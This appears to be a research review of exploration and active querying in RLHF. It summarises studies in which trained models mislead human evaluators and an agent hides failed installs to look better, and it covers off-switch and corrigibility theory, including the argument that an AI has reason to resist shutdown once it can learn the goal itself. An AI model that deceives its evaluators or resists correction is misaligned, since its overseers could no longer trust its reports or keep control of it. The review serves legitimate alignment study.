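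Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the labeler together, and allow reliability to vary by topic. They extend D-optimal design to this joint choice. For a pair with feature difference $z$, the method queries the combination with the highest

$$m^2\,\sigma'(m\,\hat\theta^\top z)\;u(z)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated reward gap, $u(z)$ is the width and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function.

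Liu and colleagues prove that this score doesn't always favor the most reliable labeler. For a reward gap of 0.5, a labeler with a factor of 3 provides about six times as much information as one with a factor of 1. For a gap of 3, the less reliable labeler provides about 40 times as much. The more reliable labeler chooses the better response almost every time, whether the gap is 3 or 5. The less reliable one errs about 5 percent of the time at a gap of 3, and that error rate can be used to estimate the size of the gap.

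Liu and colleagues' theorem supports using less reliable labelers only to estimate how much better one response is than the other. These labelers are useful because they make random errors at a known rate. To find out which response is better, one should ask the expert. The paper concludes more broadly that labelers from other fields can add valuable insights to legal questions, for example, but in the theorem they contribute no legal knowledge.

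They tested the method on PRISM, with annotators divided into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. After 5,000 labels, the reward model picked the response it scored highest from the two to four recorded for each prompt. The table gives the average human rating of its picks.

| What the method selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
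| Labelers only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Both | 69.74 | 69.78 |

On PRISM, selecting both the comparisons and the labelers gained just 1.0 and 0.5 points over random selection, and selecting only the comparisons did worse than random. In a simulation with 20 artificial labelers, however, selecting comparisons reduced the error much more than selecting labelers did. The benefit of each choice therefore depends on the data.

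The method also needs an estimate of each group's reliability. Liu and colleagues obtained it from preference data before selection began, by fitting the reward and the reliability factors together. In a simulation, the method remained stable when they randomly inflated the factors by up to 3, but systematic errors are harder to handle. Suppose nine groups prefer flattering answers and a tenth prefers accurate ones. A joint fit will tend to treat the majority's taste as the true reward and give the tenth group a factor near zero. The selection rule would then stop choosing the only group whose labels could correct the error. Comparing the labels with independently verified answers would reveal the problem.

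Such a check works only if there is a right answer. Freedman and colleagues assume that all labelers share the same values and differ only in how reliably they express them. If labelers want different things, a low reliability factor may reflect a minority view rather than unreliability. How much weight that view deserves is a question of social choice, which they leave outside their framework.

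## Whether exploration sends people outputs they misjudge

Choosing a more reliable labeler works only if somebody can tell which response is better. Exploration may make that harder, because it deliberately produces responses that labelers have rarely seen. The worry that exploration leads a policy to labelers' mistakes combines four claims:

1. Exploration bonuses favor responses unlike those in the data.
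2. People judge such responses less accurately.
3. Their errors lean toward approving bad responses.
4. Training moves the policy toward the responses that people overrate.

### A persuasive wrong answer

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A policy usually gives a plain answer whose value everyone judges correctly. It could also give one of two unfamiliar answers, which look equally good to labelers.

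| Answer | True value | Value to labelers | First estimate | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Novel and good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Suppose the unfamiliar answer is the wrong one. An optimistic policy tries it because its optimistic estimate of 0.8 exceeds the plain answer's 0.6. Labelers then prefer it to the plain answer 57 percent of the time, so its estimated quality rises to 0.9 and the error bar shrinks. The policy adopts the answer, and true quality falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If labelers had judged it correctly, they would have preferred it only 40 percent of the time, and the policy would have returned to the plain answer.

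Under pessimism, the model never gives either unfamiliar answer. This avoids a loss of 0.4 if the answer is wrong but misses a gain of 0.3 if it is good. Labels don't reveal which case holds, because labelers choose both answers equally often. If a share $q$ of the unfamiliar answers that labelers choose are good, their average true value is $0.2 + 0.7q$. Exploration therefore raises the average true value above the familiar answer's 0.6 only when $q$ is more than four in seven.

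Training without a bonus can also find the persuasive answer. If the reference policy gives the persuasive and plain answers equally often, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the persuasive one still has 35 percent of their combined probability under the first estimates. Labelers will see it often enough for its estimate to rise. The added risk from optimism comes from answers the current policy would almost never produce.

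### Unfamiliar responses

Exploration bonuses are designed to favor unfamiliar responses, but in published experiments they were often so weak that the trained models may have explored little more than the baselines.

An exploration bonus can also accidentally push a model toward answers that people are known to misjudge. Bai and colleagues suspected that their model produced novel answers by making them longer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering.

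There is less evidence that people judge unfamiliar responses less accurately. Some related evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing which examples to label, using five models and four datasets. None consistently beat random selection. The methods tended to select examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that required reading text in the image or outside knowledge. In the main dataset, about 25 to 30 percent of examples stayed hard throughout training. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly hard examples, the selection methods became up to two to three times as efficient as random selection.

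This experiment took its labels from existing datasets, so it did not measure how often people made mistakes. It shows that uncertainty can persist because a model can't learn a distinction, and a query rule may then keep requesting labels that teach the model little. Some of the hard examples would also be hard for a person. For example, the question "What is on the shelf?" has several correct answers if the shelf holds several objects. Query rules for preference training could similarly concentrate on pairs that are hard for both the reward model and the labeler, but Karamcheti and colleagues did not test this.

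Less accurate judgments can lower quality even if the errors average zero. Suppose the true values of responses have a standard deviation of 0.3. Labelers make errors that more labels would not remove, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar responses and 0.6 for unfamiliar ones. If values and errors are independent and normally distributed, a familiar response that looks 0.5 better than average is 0.45 better on average, while an unfamiliar response that looks 0.9 better is only 0.18 better. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly would still score the unfamiliar one higher. The argument against exploration therefore doesn't depend on the third claim, although a bias toward approval would increase the loss.

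### Which way people err

The best-documented bias in people's ratings is toward sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. The paper adds that changes in a rater's state may also bias ratings, and it proposes a way to audit data for this effect.

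*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward and then a more sycophantic policy. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsement and the learned reward under the base policy. One can derive a simple version from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let $s$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's view and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of the base policy's responses that do so. When $\beta$ is large, training changes this share by about

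$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(s, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average learned rewards of endorsing and other responses.

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a bias toward rare behavior has little effect. With a reward gap of 0.3, the covariance is 0.075 if half of the responses endorse the user's view, but only 0.0003 if one in a thousand does. Exploration can increase this effect. SELM, for example, replaces its reference policy after every round, so if its bonus made a behavior more common in one round, a bias toward that behavior would have a larger effect in the next.

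*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes changing training so that agreement with the user's stance cannot increase, while otherwise keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. This remedy requires developers to know which behavior to measure, but exploration may find errors that nobody has thought to measure.

People also misjudge responses because they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies labelers who form a belief about the part they can't see and choose according to the reward they expect. With unlimited comparisons, both standard training and DPO then maximize apparent reward, which is how good the model's behavior looks to the labelers.

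Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which apparent reward exceeds true reward, or zero if it doesn't, and underestimation error as the reverse. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ for a policy's average apparent reward, $J$ for its average true reward, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for its average over- and underestimation errors. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose that no policy maximizes both true and apparent reward. Switching from a policy that maximizes true reward to one that maximizes apparent reward then raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $E^+$ must rise or $E^-$ must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the model gives up true reward to look better. Their theorem doesn't require labelers to be too generous on average, because a policy that maximizes apparent reward can exploit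 both overestimates and underestimates.

In one example, a software agent installs two packages and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the labeler must guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A labeler who thinks hiding is unlikely will reward the agent for hiding a failure. An exploring agent would be more likely to discover this trick.

Even when we know exactly what labelers believe, their comparisons may not be enough to determine the reward. For example, a successful installation looks the same to them whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even unlimited comparisons can determine only the average reward of the two cases. In four tests with simulated labelers, standard training never found the best policy, but training with a reward model that accounted for the labelers' limited view found it in three.

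### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues measured how people judge a model's output before and after preference training. For question answering, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and stories of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In one experiment, the reward model learned from people's evaluations of such arguments, and in the other it learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

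They recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, who had three minutes per question. They also recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. Each group evaluated outputs from both the original and the trained model for 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced each output. The table gives error rates in percent and the change in approval in percentage points. A false positive is a wrong output that a person calls correct.

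| Task and training reward | Errors before | Errors after | False positives before | False positives after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 | +6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 | +9.4 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 | +14.3 |

People approved more outputs even though correctness barely changed. Their error rate of 58.5 percent is higher than the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the arguments misled them. Lower effort doesn't explain the change, because people used the full three minutes for both question-answering models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

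The trained model's outputs contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, outputs were correct more often, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary preference training caused these effects. They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before passing it to the model. According to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 percent of examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third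 of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories as in the original experiment but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original result also depended on the older model or the prompting. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts.

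The human evaluations are still useful evidence. People had the whole story but only three minutes to read its 5,000 tokens, which would require reading about 1,250 words a minute. Under that pressure, they were worse at judging the trained model's arguments. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces a model that argues this way. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in systems optimized for user feedback.

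Neither experiment tested exploration. Both used PPO without an exploration bonus and collected no new human labels during training. Wen and colleagues' results concern the effects of training on a flawed reward. They show that people can misjudge responses optimized for approval, but not that unfamiliarity causes the misjudgment.

### Easier judgments and fresh labels

Xie and colleagues anticipate doubts about human judgment and argue that recognizing good novel behavior is usually easier than producing it. Checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about comparing two answers. But the easier task can still be hard. Wen and colleagues' students could write tests and run each program, yet they misjudged 31 percent of programs even before the model's preference training. The argument is strongest where a reliable check exists,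 but in those cases a program can often provide the reward without a labeler.

XPO's guarantee doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that labelers have no lasting bias toward persuasive answers.

Another reply is that fresh labels correct the reward model. If an exploring policy produces gibberish that the reward model scores highly, people reject it and its estimated reward falls. Wen and colleagues consider such responses less harmful than ones that fool people, because people can recognize and reject them.

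The same process keeps bad responses that people mistake for good ones. Suppose exploration tries 100 unfamiliar responses, of which 80 are bad and look bad, ten are good and look good, and ten are bad but look good. Fresh labels eliminate the 80, but half of the remaining 20 are bad. With the values from the persuasive-answer example, those 20 have an average true value of 0.55, slightly below the plain answer's 0.6. If 15 of the 20 were good, the average would be about 0.73, above the plain answer's value. The labels improve the reward model in both cases, but exploration improves the policy only if enough of the responses people approve are good.

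### Helping people judge

One remedy is to give labelers better information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people fact-checking AI outputs, a task the paper describes as already difficult for humans. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone.

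*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Such an assistant could make people's misjudgments worse if it accepted the same wrong answer they did. Evidence that people can check seems safer, but checking it takes time. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested aids such as critiques, debates and generated test cases on subtle, misleading errors.

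Developers could limit the cost by reserving careful judgments for unfamiliar responses. Many exploration methods already score responses for novelty or uncertainty, and these scores could be used to identify the unfamiliar ones. In the persuasive-answer example, careful judges would prefer the wrong answer to the plain one 40 percent of the time, and ordinary labelers 57 percent. A small audit comparing about 65 labels from each group could detect this difference at two standard errors. Pooling the labels would be much less effective, because careful judges would have to supply about 43 percent of them before the plain answer won a majority.

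Lang and colleagues suggest a related compromise that combines a few labor-intensive judgments based on everything the model did with many easier ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting people ask the model about what they can't see, though this would help only if the model answered truthfully.

### The missing test with human labelers

No published experiment seems to compare how accurately people judge responses from a policy trained with an exploration bonus and from an otherwise identical policy trained without one. Wen and colleagues' design could be used to make this comparison. Two models would start from the same policy and train on the same number of human labels, but only one would have the bonus. New evaluators with limited time would then judge the models' answers to questions whose correct answers are known. With 250 wrong answers from each model, the test could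 detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in the false positive rate. The experiment would also have to show that the bonus changed what the model wrote.

Simulated labelers cannot replace the people in such a test. The XPO experiment used a preference model to choose the better response, and Asghari and colleagues used one simulator both to supply labels and to judge the trained model. If the simulator scores the persuasive answer at 0.9, an experiment like theirs would record an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 while true quality fell from 0.6 to 0.2. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the models they trained and makes more complex choices. This reasonably addresses the concern that simulated preferences are too easy to learn, but it doesn't show where people's judgments are wrong.

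Researchers can instead give a simulated labeler a known bias and measure true quality separately. Lang and colleagues did this with their software agent, and the agent began hiding errors exactly where they predicted, which confirms that training can exploit such a bias. In this kind of simulation, the harm from exploration depends on how large the bias is and which responses it affects, and researchers can learn both only from human judgments.

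## Whether asking for labels is deference to human oversight

A training system that sends its least certain comparisons to people can look as if it defers to their judgment. Researchers who study human control over AI use a stricter notion of deference. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of a "corrigible" system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even if it would by default have reasons to resist. For a system that puts questions to people, this kind of deference requires four things:

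1. It asks before it acts.
2. It holds back until a person answers.
3. It follows the answer even if its own estimate favors something else.
4. It keeps doing so as it grows more confident.

A software agent about to delete an old customer database would meet these conditions if it asked first, left the database alone while it waited for an answer, kept it if told to, and asked again about the next database even after 50 approvals in a row.

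### What a query does during training

In preference training, the training code chooses the query, for example by picking the pair of responses on which the reward heads disagree most. The policy only writes the responses, so it isn't trained to notice its own uncertainty and ask for help. Developers also normally release it without the reward heads that measured the uncertainty.

Nothing waits for the answer either. Both responses are sample text that no user will receive, and training can continue on other pairs.

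Most query rules also ignore how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose half of 100 reward heads give one birthday poem a 90 percent chance of beating another, and the other half give it 10 percent. On a medical question, 97 heads give an answer a 90 percent chance of beating its rival, and the other three give it 10 percent because they score it as dangerous. The variance of the predictions is about nine times as high for the poems, so a rule based on variance selects the poems for labeling. If the loss is 0.1 for choosing the worse poem and 100 for giving a dangerous answer, the expected losses are 0.05 and 3, and a system designed to limit harm would select the medical answers.

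Learned rewards don't reliably reflect how much is at stake, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the reward gap between two responses from how often labelers choose each one. A response that loses 99.9 percent of comparisons because it is useless gets the same gap of 6.9 as one that loses equally often because it is dangerous.

A label also has less authority than an instruction. Suppose a reward model assigns a 90 percent chance that response A's reward is higher than B's by 1, and a 10 percent chance that B's is higher by 1. After one label for B, the chance that A is better is still 77 percent, so training continues to favor A. It would take three labels in a row for B to reverse the order. This caution is reasonable because labelers make mistakes, but it means that a labeler cannot veto a response by rejecting it once.

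Queries chosen by uncertainty stop once the estimated uncertainty is gone, even if the estimate is wrong. They therefore fail all four conditions. People still shape what the model learns, but they have no say over a particular action before the model takes it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

The best argument for a connection comes from a simple game between a robot and a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the person, although it does not know how much its planned action is worth to her. Call this value $U$. The robot has three options:

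- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields $U$.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

If $p(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action of value $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[p(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

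A rational person allows the action only if it does her no harm. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, if the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −2, acting at once yields 0.4 on average and waiting yields 0.8.

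Waiting can be the robot's best option because the person's choice carries information about $U$. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event, waiting would never be better than both of its other options.

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. If the action has a 99 percent chance of being good, acting yields 0.97 and waiting yields 0.99, so a small rate of human error is enough to reverse the choice. If the person decides wrongly 5 percent of the time, the robot should still wait at 80 percent confidence, but above about 97.4 percent it does better by acting without her.

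For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $p'$ is the rate at which approval rises with the action's value and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow her interests. The second is what interference would cost if it were random. Their example of a case with little reason to defer is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

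Designers could make a robot defer more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, usefulness fell more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The robot meets the first three conditions while it is uncertain enough. It asks about an action it is about to take, waits, and lets the person stop it. A query rule shares only the robot's uncertainty about a reward that people know better. For a language model to behave like the robot, something would have to measure uncertainty after release. For example, developers could run an ensemble of reward models alongside the released model and block any action whose predicted reward had a wide error bar until a person approved it.

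### Handing control to a mentor

Under pessimistic preference training, a model learns to avoid uncertain responses but doesn't ask anyone what to do instead. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), a pessimistic agent can hand the decision to a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent has many candidate models of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold $c$, and rates each plan by its lowest value under any of them. For example, if three models have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent and $c$ is 90 percent, the agent considers the first two. A new plan worth 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other has a pessimistic value of 0.2, so the agent prefers a familiar plan worth 0.5 under both.

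To decide whether to ask, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if its pessimistic value is zero. If the mentor's sampled value is 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent in the example asks with a probability of 15 percent.

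Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's world models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-c}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the initial probability of a world model that matches reality until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so observations can't favor the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the model in the set and avoids $E$, or lets the mentor decide. With $w_E = 0.001$ and $c = 0.99999$, the bound is 99 percent. The designers don't need to know what $E$ is, but they must trust the mentor not to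 cause it.

The agent does not meet the fourth condition, since it asks less and less. But its caution doesn't depend on asking, and the bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. A system that only queries uncertain comparisons has no such protection once the queries stop.

The mentor also differs from a labeler in choosing actions rather than evaluating outputs. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Letting a person choose the action therefore avoids some of the misjudgments labelers make about unfamiliar outputs. However, the agent is intractable to compute except with very simple world models, and its performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to match its mentor.

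### Learning enough to stop deferring

A system that defers to humans because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it was uncertain about. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated.

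The LessWrong article *updated deference* makes the argument using an AI that considers three possible goals, one of which is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the goals are equally likely, and that the AI achieves a value of 1 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. People know the right goal but are less capable, so they achieve 0.6. If the AI must choose between acting on a guess, which achieves 1/3 on average, and letting people shut it down and take over, it accepts the shutdown. But it can achieve close to 1 by watching people until it knows the goal and then pursuing that goal itself. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being shut down now.

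Making human behavior uninformative would not keep an AI deferring, because the AI defers only if it expects people's actions to reflect the right goal. Permanent uncertainty would not be enough either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that seeing a person act can leave a system well short of certainty, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and one action is best under the true goal but ties for best with another action under the rival goal. Seeing the person take the first action raises the probability of the true goal only from one half to two thirds. According to *updated deference*, an AI that expects to learn nothing more averages over the remaining goals and pursues the average as if it were a fixed goal. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence,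 including people's attempts to stop it.

A system that stops deferring to people does little harm if it has learned the right goal, and *updated deference* accepts that a method guaranteed to find that goal would largely solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch would still be useful, because a person may know something about the situation that the robot doesn't. The problem is serious when the system becomes certain of a wrong goal.

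Query rules can fail in this way even if the model does no planning. Once an ensemble has converged on a biased reward, the query score falls toward zero and the system stops asking for labels. The further prediction that a system will resist shutdown applies to an agent that reasons about its own future learning, and no query rule gives a language model that kind of objective.

### When the system has the wrong reward function

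The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a programming mistake breaks this assumption. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to a person and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. With 10 percent probability, the robot's reward function has a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

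The faulty AI prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so no information about $\theta$ would change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the AI has the error and $\theta$ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average result, while all other cases together can contribute at most 1.9. Adding an off switch changes nothing as long as the AI decides whether to obey, because it calculates that continuing is worth more than shutting down.

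If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown commands, the person can get an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the AI can avoid situations where the command works. Offering the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down also fails if avoiding the shutdown switch benefits the AI even slightly.

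Misjudging the person can have a similar effect in the off-switch game. In the earlier example, a robot that is 98 percent confident should wait for a person who never errs, but it will act without her if it wrongly believes that she errs 5 percent of the time.

Carey also describes an error that checking the AI's predictions would not reveal. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats both as the same action. The AI predicts her choices perfectly, then performs the worse action every time. A reward model whose features can't distinguish two responses has the same weakness.

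Carey's preferred remedy is a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or bypass it. Similarly, separate code around a language model could block certain actions, such as payments or deletions, until a person approved them. This rule could meet all four conditions for the actions it covers, however confident the model was, provided the model could not bypass it.

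### Steering the answer

Asking a person is of little use if the system can influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In one example, the agent is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent's answer determines its reward function. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

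Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward it expects to learn on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's questions merely reveal. In the example, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree.

They tested this in a small grid world in which each step cost 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. The standard agent behaved badly in three ways:

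- When it knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.
- When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. While it remained officially undecided, it could count half of the banker's reward, so it went for the money. Its true reward was −0.1, when 0.9 was possible.
- When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, it asked the father because he was nearer. Its average true reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

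In the third case, the agent could not shift the average answer, but its choice of parent still determined which answer it got, so avoiding riggable learning is not always enough.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn what the answer would have been under a fixed default policy, such as always going to the mother. The agent's actual behavior then has no effect on the right answer. However, the designers must settle in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for deference, because people want to be able to correct a system in ways they didn't plan for.

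The usual preference training loop gives the policy less incentive to influence its labels than these agents have. Each update raises the current learned reward without accounting for how a response might change later labels. If the policy's responses mislead labelers, the effect is unplanned. The incentive would be closer to the one in the grid world if developers trained an agent on whole conversations and rewarded it based on the user's final verdict, because the agent could then learn which questions to ask and which to avoid.

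### Asking about hypothetical behavior

The closest practical method to asking before acting is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It has three stages:

1. Learn a model of the environment from recorded behavior.
2. Use the model to generate hypothetical behavior, have a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train an ensemble of reward models on the labels. Repeat until the reward models converge.
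3. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned reward.

ReQueST asks people to label four kinds of behavior: those on which the reward model ensemble disagrees, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike anything labeled so far. The high-reward queries can expose cases where the reward model is confidently wrong, which a rule based on disagreement would miss. The low-reward queries show people which behavior the model classifies as unsafe. To keep the examples understandable, ReQueST can also favor behavior that is likely under the environment model.

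In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. Agents trained on labels of real behavior failed 75 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check, with a training environment where the other methods would rarely encounter the trap, so the size of ReQueST's advantage is weak evidence about other tasks. A program that knew the true reward provided all the labels.

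*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested the method with real people on collecting objects in a three-dimensional environment. They spent 160 hours demonstrating safe exploration and 10 hours giving feedback on hypothetical behavior. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer instances of unsafe behavior during training than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and most of the remaining instances were mistakes by the human demonstrators.

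ReQueST meets the first condition for the kinds of behavior it generates, because people judge them before the agent can act on them. Whether it waits until people are satisfied depends on who ends the questioning. The published algorithm stops querying when the reward models converge, but Reddy and colleagues also describe letting the user continue until satisfied with what the model has learned, which is closer to a veto over deployment. After deployment, the agent makes no more queries and plans with the ensemble's average prediction, so it does not slow down or seek help when the reward models disagree. A danger missing from the environment model may also never have appeared in a query.
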